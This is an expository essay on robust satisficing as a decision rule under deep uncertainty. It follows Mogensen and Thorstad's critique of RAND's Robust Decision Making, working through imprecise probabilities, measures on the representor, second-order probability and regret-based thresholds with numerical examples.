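# Robust satisficing as a decision rule for long-term policy under deep uncertainty

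## Deep uncertainty, Robust Decision Making and the rule under examination

Robust satisficing is a rule for choosing between policies when the evidence does not justify any one set of probabilities for their results. A decision-maker who follows it picks the policy that is good enough, by some stated standard, across the largest share of the possibilities considered. The rule comes from engineers, operations researchers and policy analysts who work on problems such as water supply and climate policy. Their field is called decision-making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) and has had its own professional organisation since December 2015.

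Philosophers had paid the rule little attention when Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad asked in *Tough enough?* (2020) whether it is defensible. The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, where both were then based, issued it as a working paper that November, and *Synthese* published a revised version in 2022. The revised version starts from nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. Policy on any of these may affect human civilisation for hundreds or thousands of years, and nobody can forecast effects that far ahead with much confidence.

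### Expected value and the levels of uncertainty

The standard tool for choosing under uncertainty is expected value, the average of a policy's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for $10 million, and a flood without the barrier would cost it $100 million. If the chance of a flood is 20 percent, going without the barrier has an expected cost of 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million, and the town should build. At 5 percent the expected cost falls to $5 million, and the town should not build. The options break even at 10 percent. Now suppose the town's hydrologists report that the chance is somewhere between 2 and 30 percent, and that their data favour no figure within that range. The town can still calculate an expected value for any figure it picks, but whether it should build depends on whether the chance is above 10 percent, and the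 data don't settle that.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa drew the best-known distinction between certainty, risk and uncertainty in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities, as in a fair lottery. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful. The town's situation fits none of these well, because its hydrologists know something about the chance of a flood but cannot put a number on it.

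DMDU researchers have therefore looked for finer gradations. In *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) proposed a scale from complete knowledge, which nobody attains, to total ignorance. Statistical uncertainty is the level closest to complete knowledge, and probabilities describe it adequately; measurement error is their standard example. At the next level, scenario uncertainty, analysts can list a range of possible outcomes but understand the mechanisms behind them too poorly to give any outcome a probability. In recognised ignorance, analysts do not know how the parts of the system relate to one another, so even the basis for scenarios is weak. In total ignorance, people do not know that they do not know.

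Walker and colleagues also distinguish the level of uncertainty from its location, which may be a model's boundaries, equations, inputs or parameters. For example, a modeller can be confident about the inputs while having little idea whether the equations are right.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level to the scale, between statistical and scenario uncertainty, for cases in which the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single value. The town belongs at this level. They also ask where to put unawareness, the failure to conceive of some relevant possibility. It fits the deepest levels most naturally, and parts of DMDU practice seem designed to reduce it, but they find no clear sign that DMDU researchers base the case for robust satisficing on it.

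Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the evidence does not justify a single probability distribution over outcomes, and may not even settle which model or possibilities to consider. Some definitions are broader. The one from the field's 2019 handbook, which Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty* reproduces, also covers cases in which the parties to a decision cannot agree on how a system works or which of its outcomes matter.

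Few in the field reject expected value outright. Robert Lempert, who led the development of the method described below, and his co-authors accept in a 2006 article that analysts should look for the optimal policy when risks are well defined. They object to doing so when uncertainty is deeper, and climate policy illustrates why. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, point out that there is no good information on the probabilities of the key quantities, and that much of the political dispute over climate change is about those quantities. They add that no model can reliably estimate how likely each long-run future is. An analyst who picks one probability distribution anyway will get a definite recommendation, but anyone who expected something different has little reason to accept it, and a policy that is best under that distribution may be disastrous under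 another that is equally consistent with the evidence.

### Robust Decision Making in a study of climate policy

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a method of testing policies by computer simulation across many possible futures. Lempert and his colleagues developed it around 2000 at RAND, an American policy research organisation. It builds on two older methods. In scenario planning, an organisation makes detailed plans for two or three imagined futures. In assumption-based planning, it looks for the assumptions that would make its plan fail if they turned out to be wrong. RDM uses computers to apply both ideas to hundreds or thousands of futures.

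Mogensen and Thorstad explain the method using a study by Robalino and Lempert, who at the time called their approach "exploratory modeling". Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy technology as well as tax carbon. In textbook economics, the tax alone is the most efficient policy unless markets fail in some way, and nobody knew how badly markets for new energy technology would fail.

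The analysts began by building an agent-based model of the system, which simulates many separate decision-makers and adds up the results. Each agent is a producer that chooses among high-emission energy such as coal, medium-emission energy such as natural gas, and low-emission energy such as renewables or new nuclear plants. Agents differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much risk they will accept. They learn how well a technology performs by asking others who have used it, and a technology can become cheaper as more agents adopt it. Early adopters may therefore benefit everyone who adopts later, but the market does not pay them for this.

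Robalino and Lempert then defined three strategies: a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and the two combined. Both instruments adapt to events. The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5 percent a year, but drops back to $100 if the world economy stops growing. The subsidy ends permanently once low-emission technology holds half the market, or if it has not reached a fifth after 15 years.

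The model has more than 40 parameters, many of them poorly known. The analysts set a plausible range for each instead of assigning probabilities, and required the model as a whole to reproduce known facts, including the energy mix and carbon emissions of 1995. They also ruled out futures in which a new technology takes less than 20 years to go from 1 to 50 percent of the market, a limit that still allows faster adoption than energy technologies have historically achieved. A search algorithm found 1,611 combinations of parameter values that met these requirements. Even with these constraints, projected emissions over the following century ranged from about 1 to more than 30 billion tons a year across the combinations.

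Results in so many dimensions are hard to interpret, so Robalino and Lempert looked for the parameters that mattered most. A statistical analysis of the market share of low-emission technology in 2045 led them to concentrate on four: how fast costs fall with use, how much agents learn from one another, how risk-averse agents are, and how much agents' preferences differ. They added a fifth for the damage from climate change, then varied these five over a grid and held the remaining parameters at their averages.

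Robalino and Lempert scored the strategies at each point of the grid by regret, the gap between a policy's result and that of the best available policy in the same circumstances. For the town, not building the barrier has a regret of $90 million if the flood comes, because the town loses $100 million instead of $10 million. Building it has a regret of $10 million if no flood comes. Robalino and Lempert measured results by the present value of world economic output from 1995 to 2045.

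They find that the tax alone does best where agents are much alike, learn little from each other and see little fall in costs, roughly the conditions textbooks assume. Once differences between agents, learning and cost reductions are more than negligible, the combined policy does better. The subsidy alone is never a good response. The pattern is somewhat irregular. In one set of runs with moderate climate damages, the combined policy gained when agents were either barely or strongly averse to risk, while the tax did relatively well in between.

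Probabilities entered only at this stage, when Robalino and Lempert asked what odds a policymaker would have to give to a world of strong market imperfections, or of serious climate damage, before preferring the combined policy. Odds of about one to two on strong imperfections were enough. To map these odds, they gave a chosen weight to one end of an index of market imperfections and spread the rest evenly over the index's other five values, although the method was meant to do without unsupported probabilities.

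Because the grid covered only five parameters, the conclusion might have failed elsewhere, so the analysts finally searched about 5,000 points across the whole range of possibilities for cases where the tax alone would win. Most of the cases they found involved little or no learning between agents, which fits the original finding. A new group consisted of futures in which higher energy prices do not slow growth at all. At some other points, the results varied so much from run to run that the analysts could not tell which policy was better. They treat the search as strong corroboration but acknowledge that it cannot rule out other exceptions. They also acknowledge that random questioning between agents is almost certainly a poor model of how real firms learn. The study therefore supports the combined policy as a hedge for anyone who takes market imperfections seriously, but it does not establish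 how serious those imperfections are.

### The rule, and the claim that RDM only frames decisions

Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes recommended in a 2003 RAND book that decision-makers look for policies that "perform reasonably well compared to the alternatives across a wide range of plausible scenarios". They also define a robust strategy as "one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures". They do not say how small the regret must be, and Mogensen and Thorstad presume that each decision-maker sets the limit. In a second form of the rule, the analyst calculates a policy's expected value under each of many plausible probability distributions and counts how many of them make it acceptable. If the town will accept an expected cost of up to $12 million, the barrier is acceptable at every probability between 2 and 30 percent, because it costs $10 million whatever happens.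 Going without it is acceptable only up to 12 percent, so the rule favours building.

RDM's developers may not want a decision rule at all. Lempert and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that "RDM does not determine the best strategy" and that its purpose is to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider. In 2019 Lempert again described it as a method for framing problems. Yet in 2002 he had given advice about how to choose, writing that robustness and satisficing are "particularly appropriate for situations of deep uncertainty" as criteria for assessing strategies.

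The philosopher Casey Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018) divides a decision into two stages, framing the problem and choosing an option. Framing involves drawing up the options, working out which contingencies matter and sorting those into a manageable number of cases. Decision theorists have concentrated on the second stage and usually take a finished table of options and possible states of the world as given. DMDU researchers put most of their effort into the first, and Helgeson suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies there. On this reading, RDM mainly contributes advice on framing, which philosophers have neglected, rather than a new decision rule.

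Helgeson is persuasive about where the effort goes, but an example in the same article shows how hard it is to keep a decision rule out of the framing. David Groves and Lempert studied water management in southern California, comparing 24 strategies in a model with 16 uncertain inputs. They took one strategy as the base case and counted it as failing wherever another strategy cost less by more than a set amount, which is a limit on regret. An algorithm then searched for simple descriptions of the conditions behind the failures. It produced two scenarios, defined by only three of the inputs, that together contained 75 percent of the failures. With a different limit, the managers might have seen different scenarios. They would have been free to choose a strategy however they wished, but a satisficing standard had already helped determine which scenarios they saw. Helgeson allows for this, remarking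 that norms for framing and norms for choosing may depend on each other.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply similarly that anyone who designs a decision-support tool must assume something about what makes a decision good, or they could not tell which information to highlight. Lempert also objected to them that RDM analysts sometimes compare the results of several rules and so are not committed to this one. They accept this but answer that the recommendation of robustness and satisficing is distinctive enough to deserve scrutiny in its own right. That seems fair, because a user can adopt RDM's simulations and ignore the rule, and objections to the rule do not undermine the simulations.

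### A namesake, and the choices an analyst faces

"Robust satisficing" is also the name of a different rule in info-gap decision theory, another DMDU method. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, who developed info-gap, and two co-authors defined the rule in 2011 as "maximizing the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome". An info-gap analyst starts from a best guess, asks how wrong it can be before each policy's results become unsatisfactory, and chooses the policy that tolerates the largest error.

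The info-gap rule and the RDM rule can disagree. Suppose a farmer's best guess for the chance of a wet season is 40 percent, but the evidence does not rule out any figure between 0 and 100. Millet gives a satisfactory expected harvest if the chance is at most 60 percent, and rice does if it is at least 25 percent. The info-gap rule favours millet, because the guess can be off by 20 percentage points before millet's expected harvest becomes unsatisfactory, but by only 15 for rice. The RDM rule favours rice, because rice is satisfactory over 75 percent of the whole range and millet over only 60 percent. Mogensen and Thorstad examine only the RDM rule.

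For simplicity, Mogensen and Thorstad also limit the subject to uncertainty about facts. Lempert, Popper and Bankes want a strategy to do well on different measures of value too, so that people who disagree about what matters could still agree on what to do. Leaving this out matters for long-term policy, where people disagree about the worth of outcomes as well as their likelihood.

Even within these limits, an analyst must settle several things that the rule's wording leaves open. The town's analyst must first decide whether the policy has to be robust to the two possible futures, flood and no flood, or to the many probabilities of a flood that the evidence allows. To identify the largest share of those probabilities, the analyst must also decide how much each part of the range counts. One option is to count every percentage point equally, much as Martin Starr did in the domain criterion,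 the older rule from which Lempert drew inspiration. Someone must then define what is good enough, either as a fixed level or as a limit on regret, which is usual in RDM but which Mogensen and Thorstad reject. The level chosen can change which policy the rule favours. If the town insists on an expected cost of no more than $8 million, the barrier fails at every probability, going without it passes from 2 to 8 percent, and the rule now favours leaving the town unprotected. A council that balks at this result must also decide whether to follow the rule at all, which depends partly on whether it treats the rule as a standard of correct choice or as a working method that usually serves well.

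## Choosing what a policy must be robust to, and how to weigh it

Three invented policies will make these choices easier to compare. Suppose the world will be in either a good state or a bad one, and the probability p of the bad state may be anything from 0 to 1. Policy A does very well in the good state and yields nothing in the bad one. Policy B yields the same in both. Policy C, like heavy insurance, yields most of its benefit in the bad state.

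| Policy | Good state | Bad state | Expected value | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 − 100p | 80 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 10 + 90p | 28 | 91 |

The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change in 2012, accepted that the evidence does not determine all the relevant probabilities. He still advised settling on a best guess and maximising expected value: "do your best with probabilities and values." An analyst whose best guess is 0.2 would then choose A. But the evidence does not exclude 0.9, at which A is worth only a sixth as much as B. Mogensen and Thorstad see the danger of such reversals as the core case for robustness.

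Broome's approach does give weight to unlikely disasters. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, argued that an improbable catastrophe may matter more than anything likely to happen, much as a homeowner buys a fire extinguisher without expecting a fire. But the article also notes that research groups had published different probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of greenhouse gas concentrations. More than half of these distributions put the chance of a figure above 6.7°C at over 5 percent. The weight given to disaster therefore depends on which distribution one adopts, and one must choose before applying Broome's rule. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) avoids this choice by attaching an interval of probabilities to each term on its likelihood scale and reporting a level of confidence alongside.

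### Five rules for a set of probabilities

Philosophers who think that evidence can fail to support a single probability usually work with a representor, R, the set of all probability functions that the evidence does not rule out. A probability function assigns a probability to every possibility under consideration. In the example, each value of p corresponds to one function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the representor to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. The decision-maker needs a rule for acting when the members disagree, and Mogensen and Thorstad consider five.

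| Rule | How it works | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | A policy is permissible if it has the highest expected value on at least one function in R | A, B and C are all permissible |
| Maximal | A policy is permissible if no single rival has a higher expected value on every function in R | A, B and C are all permissible |
| Conservative | A policy is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on every function in R | None is permissible |
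| MaxMinEU | Policies rank by their lowest expected value in R | B wins, with 60 against 0 for A and 10 for C |
| HurwiczEU | Policies rank by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expected values in R | With equal weights B wins, with 60 against 50 for A and 55 for C |

Liberal permits all three policies because A is best when p is below 0.4, B is best between 0.4 and about 0.56, and C is best above that. Maximal permits every policy that Liberal permits, since no rival can beat a policy on every function if that policy is best on one of them. Maximal can also permit policies that are never best. For example, a fourth policy worth 70 in the good state and 40 in the bad one would never be best, because A beats it when p is below 0.43 and B beats it when p is above 0.33. Liberal therefore excludes it, but Maximal permits it because none of A, B and C beats it over the whole range.

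Mogensen and Thorstad object that under these two rules a single probability function can make a policy permissible, however many others count against it. Conservative has the opposite fault, since a single function is enough to exclude a policy, and in the example each policy is excluded by at least one function.

The objection is less damaging to Liberal if the rule is only a first filter. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, used the same test under the name "E-admissibility" and then allowed further tests to narrow the field. One of these compares the worst results that the remaining options could produce, and in the example it selects B. But this test is open to the complaint that Mogensen and Thorstad make about MaxMinEU and HurwiczEU, that only extreme probabilities affect the choice.

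Choosing B, as MaxMinEU does, hardly seems reckless, so we need a different example to support the complaint. Suppose the economy has three possible states: classical (markets work as textbooks assume), moderate market failure and severe market failure. One policy yields 91, 15 and 11 in these states, and another yields 90, 80 and 10. If R contains every way of distributing probability over the three states, the lowest and highest expected values are 11 and 91 for the first policy and 10 and 90 for the second. MaxMinEU therefore favours the first policy, as does HurwiczEU at any weighting. Yet the first policy is only 1 point better in the classical and severe failure states and 65 points worse under moderate failure, so the second has the higher expected value whenever the chance of moderate failure exceeds 1 in 66.

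A simpler version of the complaint is that HurwiczEU would give the same answer if all the moderate functions were deleted from R. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this version because many philosophers follow Levi in requiring representors to be convex, so that any weighted average of two members is also a member. On that view, nobody could rationally delete the moderate functions while keeping the extremes. Comparing two policies that differ mainly under the moderate functions makes the same point without deleting anything.

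### Measuring the representor

All these objections rely on the claim that a rule's verdict depends on one or two functions when many more support a different verdict. It isn't enough that some function counts against A, because some function counts against every policy. If that were enough, Conservative would be right to permit none. Counting the functions can't show that more of them support one verdict, because there are infinitely many values of p between 0 and 0.4 and, in the mathematical sense, exactly as many between 0.4 and 1. To say that more of R supports one policy than another, an analyst needs a measure, μ, which assigns sizes to parts of R.

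Starr's domain criterion supplies such a measure. It treats every probability assignment as equally likely and ranks each policy by the probability that it is best under a randomly drawn assignment. In the example, this means measuring the share of the range of p on which each policy is best. The shares are 0.40 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.44 for C, so C ranks first, even though it is the worst of the three whenever p is below 0.47. Robust satisficing counts the assignments under which a policy is good enough rather than best, but it needs a measure just as much.

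Starr presented the domain criterion as an improvement on the Laplace criterion, which gives every state the same probability and maximises expected value. If each state has a probability of one half, the expected values are 50 for A, 60 for B and 55 for C, so the Laplace criterion selects B. Starr thought it unwise to rely so heavily on one assignment of probabilities. But the domain criterion's result depends on one assignment of weights, and the range can be weighted equally in more than one way.

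For example, suppose the bad state occurs only if two independent safeguards both fail, and each fails with the same unknown chance, the square root of p. An analyst who knows nothing about the safeguards has as much reason to weight all values of that chance equally as to weight all values of p equally. Another analyst might care about the chance that the bad state occurs in both of two independent periods, which is p squared. Spreading the weight evenly over p, over its square root, or over its square gives the policies quite different shares.

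| Equal weight over | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| p squared | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| the square root of p | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example of the same kind, in connection with an argument by the philosopher Jacob Chandler. How long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls are essentially one feature of the climate system, but each quantity is the inverse of the other, so spreading weight evenly over the values of one spreads it unevenly over the values of the other. Chandler used this point against expressing complete ignorance with a single probability distribution. The set of all probability functions avoids this problem because it stays the same whichever quantity is used to describe it, but the problem returns once an analyst places a measure on the set.

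The shares also depend on which probability functions R includes. If the evidence excluded values of p above 0.9, A's share would be 0.44 and C's would be 0.38, so A would win. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?*, discusses whether including a probability function requires a positive reason or only that the evidence does not contradict it. An analyst who required positive reasons might well drop the highest values of p, which would change the chosen policy in this example.

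### The second-order probability objection

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a different objection. Starr's measure is explicitly a second-order probability, meaning the probability that a given probability function is the correct one. DMDU researchers object to relying on a unique probability distribution, so it would be odd for them to rely on a unique second-order distribution.

It may also be incoherent. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) considered using second-order probabilities to express that people feel surer of some of their probability judgments than of others. He observed, crediting Max Woodbury, that anyone who has second-order probabilities can average over them to get an ordinary probability for the event, which brings back the single number they were supposed to replace.

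Mogensen and Thorstad derive this result from a principle of deference. Suppose there is one credence, or degree of belief, in a hypothesis H that the evidence uniquely supports, and call it Ev(H). A rational person who learned that Ev(H) was 0.2 would presumably adopt 0.2 as their own credence. In general,

Pr(H | Ev(H) = x) = x.

A person who does not know Ev(H) can still divide the possibilities according to its value, multiply each value by the probability that it is the correct one, and add up the results. The law of total probability then gives

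Pr(H) = the sum, over all values x, of x × Pr(Ev(H) = x).

An analyst who gives equal second-order weight to 0.2 and 0.6 as the correct value of p is therefore committed to p = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. At p = 0.4, A and B each have an expected value of 60, and C has 46. The same calculation causes trouble for the domain criterion, which recommends C. Equal weight over the whole range of p averages to 0.5, where B has the highest expected value.

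A defender could accept the average and still count shares, which would use second-order probabilities for something other than averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that such uses might have a place in decisions, but notes that any theory built on them would depart from orthodox expected value theory as much as one based on representors does. However, RDM's developers accept expected value as the right standard when risks are well defined, and it is hard to see why someone with a definite probability of 0.5 should use any other.

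The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Nils-Eric Sahlin replied to Savage that the spread of a second-order distribution carries information that its average leaves out. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that this would show only that second-order probabilities are not superfluous, and that the person who has them is still committed to a first-order probability. Kevin Dorst has challenged the deference principle, arguing that people who know their own credences could not satisfy it while being uncertain in a particular way about which credences are rational. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the challenge but still find the principle very plausible, and they note that similar principles about objective chances lead to the same result.

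Adding more levels doesn't help either. Savage thought that second-order probabilities would lead to an endless hierarchy, and that the averaging objection would apply to all of it. In *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, Hibshman and Weninger (2021) develop a model with confidences about confidences. They conjecture that if the higher-order sets contain all possible probability functions, the highest-order confidences converge in the limit on a uniform distribution over the first-order set. If that is right, equal weighting would have a better basis than Starr's stipulation. But an analyst who used the resulting distribution as a second-order probability could still average over it to get a single number.

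### Whether one probability function is the correct one

Mogensen and Thorstad reply, on behalf of robust satisficing, that μ need not be a probability measure. Probabilities apply to a sample space, which is a set of ways things could be, exactly one of which is realised. R is a sample space only if exactly one of its members is correct, and James Joyce, a leading defender of imprecise probabilities, denies that one has to be. Joyce argues that when the evidence is incomplete or equivocal, even an ideally rational person's opinions should be incomplete or equivocal in the same way. The whole set R then represents the right response to the evidence, and no single member does. In that case, the size of a part of R is not a probability, just as a country's share of a continent's land area is not a probability.

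Levi had drawn much the same distinction in 1985. On the "black box" reading, a person has a precise credence in every proposition, and the set of probability functions contains hypotheses about what those credences are. Levi favoured the "permissibility" reading, on which several probability functions are permissible at once and the person has no single precise credence to be discovered.

The two readings support different choices in an example devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely, so on the black box reading at least one is a mistake. On Levi's reading, every probability for black from zero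 to two thirds is permissible. Each of the two preferred bets is best under some of these probabilities, so a rational person may choose both.

Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people the reply will persuade. Some may suspect that a measure on R appeals to us only because we are implicitly treating R as a sample space. DMDU researchers' descriptions of their own subject are a further problem. Lempert, Popper and Bankes wrote in 2003 that there is "simply no way of knowing the likelihood of the key events" in the long-term future, and the field's 2019 handbook also describes likelihoods as unknown. Calling a likelihood unknown naturally suggests that it has a correct value, which is the black box reading.

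The reply also doesn't settle the choice of measure, and arguably makes it harder. Evidence about which function is correct can at least guide a second-order probability. If no function is correct, it is unclear what evidence could favour weighing p equally over weighing its square root equally. Yet under the domain criterion, C wins with the first weighting and A wins with the second.

### Robustness across futures

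The reply is not available for the most common form of RDM, which tests policies against possible futures instead of probability functions. Exactly one future will come about, so a set of possible futures is a sample space on any view. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is harder here to evade the charge that probabilities have come in "via the back door".

An early definition of robustness in operations research supports the charge. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta considered planners whose first decision closes off some long-run plans and leaves others open. They defined the robustness of a first decision as the share of acceptable plans it leaves open. If there are 20 acceptable plans and building in the north keeps 12 of them available, its robustness is 0.6. They pointed out that this is equivalent to using the Laplace criterion with a utility of 1 for every acceptable outcome and 0 for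 every other. If an RDM analyst prefers one policy to another because it is satisfactory in 600 of 1,000 simulated futures and its rival in only 500, the analyst ranks them the same way as someone who thinks all the futures are equally likely and cares only about whether the outcome is satisfactory.

The analyst could accept this openly. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn (1980) defended giving each of n states a probability of 1/n under complete ignorance. But the result then depends on how the analyst divides up the states. If the good state in the first example is split into two, say with and without a change of government, the bad state's probability falls from a half to a third. The expected values are then about 67 for A, 60 for B and 40 for C, so A replaces B as the best option under the Laplace criterion. The simulated futures in an RDM study have the same problem, since their proportions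 depend on the ranges and spacing the analysts chose for the inputs.

Mogensen and Thorstad say only that the problem "may be answerable" for the version that uses probability functions. An analyst who doubts that it is can do without a measure by reporting which probabilities favour which policy, much as Robalino and Lempert did when they mapped the odds that favour a combined tax and subsidy. For the three policies, the analyst would tell the decision-maker that A is best up to a probability of 0.4, B from there to about 0.56, and C above that. This describes the problem accurately but doesn't give the decision-maker a rule for choosing among the three.

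## Setting the threshold and choosing a policy

An analyst with a measure μ can use that report to choose a policy, but must still decide whether to count the functions on which a policy is best, as the domain criterion does, or those on which it is good enough. Both counts favour policies that do well on many functions, so wanting robustness does not explain why RDM's developers preferred "good enough" to "best". Mogensen and Thorstad look for a reason in the literature on satisficing, and then in the theory of voting.

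### What "satisficing" means

The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing as a way of searching. Someone selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. The seller doesn't have to wait longer or work out whether waiting would be worthwhile. The 2003 RAND book likens robustness to Simon's idea, since both involve a minimum standard of performance.

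Mogensen and Thorstad accept that the need to limit search effort can justify parts of RDM, such as Robalino and Lempert's use of a sample of parameter values instead of the full range. But it cannot justify RDM's rule for choosing a policy, because the computer has already worked out how each policy performs by the time an analyst applies the rule. Settling for less than the best at that point saves no effort.

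The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses "satisficing" more broadly, for any reliance on heuristics in place of optimising. Robust satisficing loosely fits this usage because it does not maximise expected value, although it does maximise the share of functions on which a policy is satisfactory. Mogensen and Thorstad see no problem in that. A person who compares two flats by counting the respects in which each is better also maximises a number, and few would call that optimising in any objectionable sense. But Gigerenzer's usage covers so many rules of thumb that fitting it is no reason to adopt robust satisficing.

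The philosopher Michael Slote claimed, more boldly, that a person may sometimes choose less than the best even when the best is just as easy to get. In one of his examples, a house seller may accept a good offer despite having a higher one. In another, which Mogensen and Thorstad discuss in their working paper, a dying man in a fairy tale gets one wish and asks that his family be comfortably well off, though he could have made them richer and would have preferred to. Slote's seller, like an RDM analyst, can see all the options being compared. But Slote's claim is contentious, and it concerns what a person is permitted to do, so it isn't a reason to prefer the policy that is satisfactory on the most functions over the policy that is best on the most.

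### Probability functions as voters

For any policy o, let M(o) be the set of functions in R on which o has the highest expected value, and S(o) the set on which its expected value is satisfactory. The domain criterion gives o the score μ(M(o)), and robust satisficing gives it μ(S(o)). Each rule permits any policy with the highest score.

Philosophers often compare the probability functions in a representor to voters. The domain criterion then corresponds to plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing corresponds to approval voting, in which each voter may vote for every acceptable option. Some of the arguments for approval voting in Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn's 1983 book concern voters who misrepresent their preferences, which probability functions cannot do, but Mogensen and Thorstad think the argument about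 vote-splitting carries over.

Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins under plurality voting. But if the ballot offers two versions of it, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters divide evenly, each version gets 30 percent and the tax alone wins, although most voters still want a subsidy. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would presumably approve of the other as well, and the tax alone would lose.

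The same thing can happen to policies A, B and C. With equal weight on every value of p, C wins under the domain criterion because it is best on 44 percent of the range, against 40 percent for A. Adding C2, a slightly milder form of insurance that yields 17 in the good state and 98 in the bad one, makes A the winner. C2 is best for p between about 0.53 and 0.78, and C was previously best on most of that interval. C's share falls to 22 percent and C2 gets 25 percent, while A's stays at 40 percent.

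Mogensen and Thorstad use a condition from the economist Amartya Sen, condition α, to define the fault. Let f(P, S) be the winners when voters with preferences P choose from a set of options S. Condition α requires that

if x is in f(P, S), and S′ is a subset of S that contains x, then x is in f(P, S′).

This requirement means that a winning option still wins when other options are removed. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a University of Washington problem set, calls it "Chernoff's condition". A diner violates it by choosing chocolate cake over lemon cake and ice cream, then switching to lemon on hearing that the ice cream has run out. The domain criterion also violates it, because it selects A from the four policies but C once C2 is removed.

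Robust satisficing meets the condition if "satisfactory" means exceeding a threshold that does not depend on the other policies. Each policy's score then depends only on its own expected values, so removing another policy cannot lower it. Mogensen and Thorstad call this version fixed threshold robust satisficing. With a threshold of 50, B scores 1.00, C scores 0.56 and A scores 0.50. B still has the highest score when C2 is added, since C2 scores 0.59.

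They consider vote-splitting a greater concern here than in elections, where parties can agree not to run similar candidates. The number of policies also depends largely on how an analyst describes them. An analyst can divide one subsidy into many versions that begin in different months or differ by a dollar a ton. A rule that violates condition α may produce a different result after each division, even though neither the world nor the evidence has changed.

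### Limits on regret

The voting argument supports robust satisficing only in its fixed-threshold version, which is not the usual one in RDM. The RAND book measures a strategy's regret in each future against the best strategy found in a search, so whether a strategy is satisfactory depends on which others the search includes. If the regret limit is zero, a policy is satisfactory only in futures where it is best, and the rule becomes the domain criterion.

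Suppose a policy is satisfactory at a given p when its expected value is within 20 of the best available. Among the original three policies, C has the highest score. Suppose we then add D, an extreme form of insurance that loses 150 in the good state and yields 140 in the bad one. D is the best policy when p is above 0.8, which raises the standard for the others. C's regret now exceeds 20 when p is above 0.9, so its score drops by a tenth. A then has the highest score, narrowly ahead of B, although D is satisfactory on only 30 percent of the range.

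| What the rule counts | A | B | C | Added policy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a policy is best | 0.400 | 0.156 | 0.444 | none | C |
| The same, with C2 added | 0.400 | 0.131 | 0.222 | 0.247 | A |
| Where it yields at least 50 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.556 | none | B |
| The same, with C2 added | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.556 | 0.593 | B |
| Where its regret is at most 20 | 0.579 | 0.578 | 0.632 | none | C |
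| The same, with D added | 0.579 | 0.578 | 0.532 | 0.300 | A |

This result is perverse as well as unstable, because D does well only when the bad state is very likely, yet adding it to the options favours A, which yields nothing in that state. The problem can arise in practice, since RDM's developers encourage participants to propose new strategies during an analysis.

RAND defends regret by arguing that decision-makers want strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". The book also describes relative regret, which divides the shortfall by the best attainable result, on the ground that falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. Relative regret depends on the available options just as much as absolute regret does.

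Mogensen and Thorstad reply that avoiding spoilers, losing options whose presence changes which option wins, should count for much more than avoiding the appearance of foolishness. RAND's defence also assumes that people will later know how the alternatives would have turned out. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, considers decision-makers who may learn only the result of their own action. In one of his examples, a person who wants to minimise their worst possible regret chooses one action if they will learn the true state and another if they will learn only the payoff. For a policy whose effects unfold over centuries, probably no one will ever know how the alternatives would have turned out.

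Mogensen and Thorstad's other reply is that a catastrophe is bad relative to a level that does not depend on what anyone can do, and that policy on catastrophic risks should use such a level. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we discovered at the same moment that nobody could prevent it any longer. Yet every policy would have zero regret, because none could have done better.

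This argument applies more easily to outcomes than to expected values. At p = 0.5, A has an even chance of yielding nothing, but its expected value is 50, so it meets the threshold. An analyst who considers yielding nothing catastrophic could instead limit the probability of that outcome to, say, 10 percent, and A would then pass only if p is at most 0.1. This is still a fixed threshold, since Mogensen and Thorstad let the analyst choose the dimension on which to measure performance.

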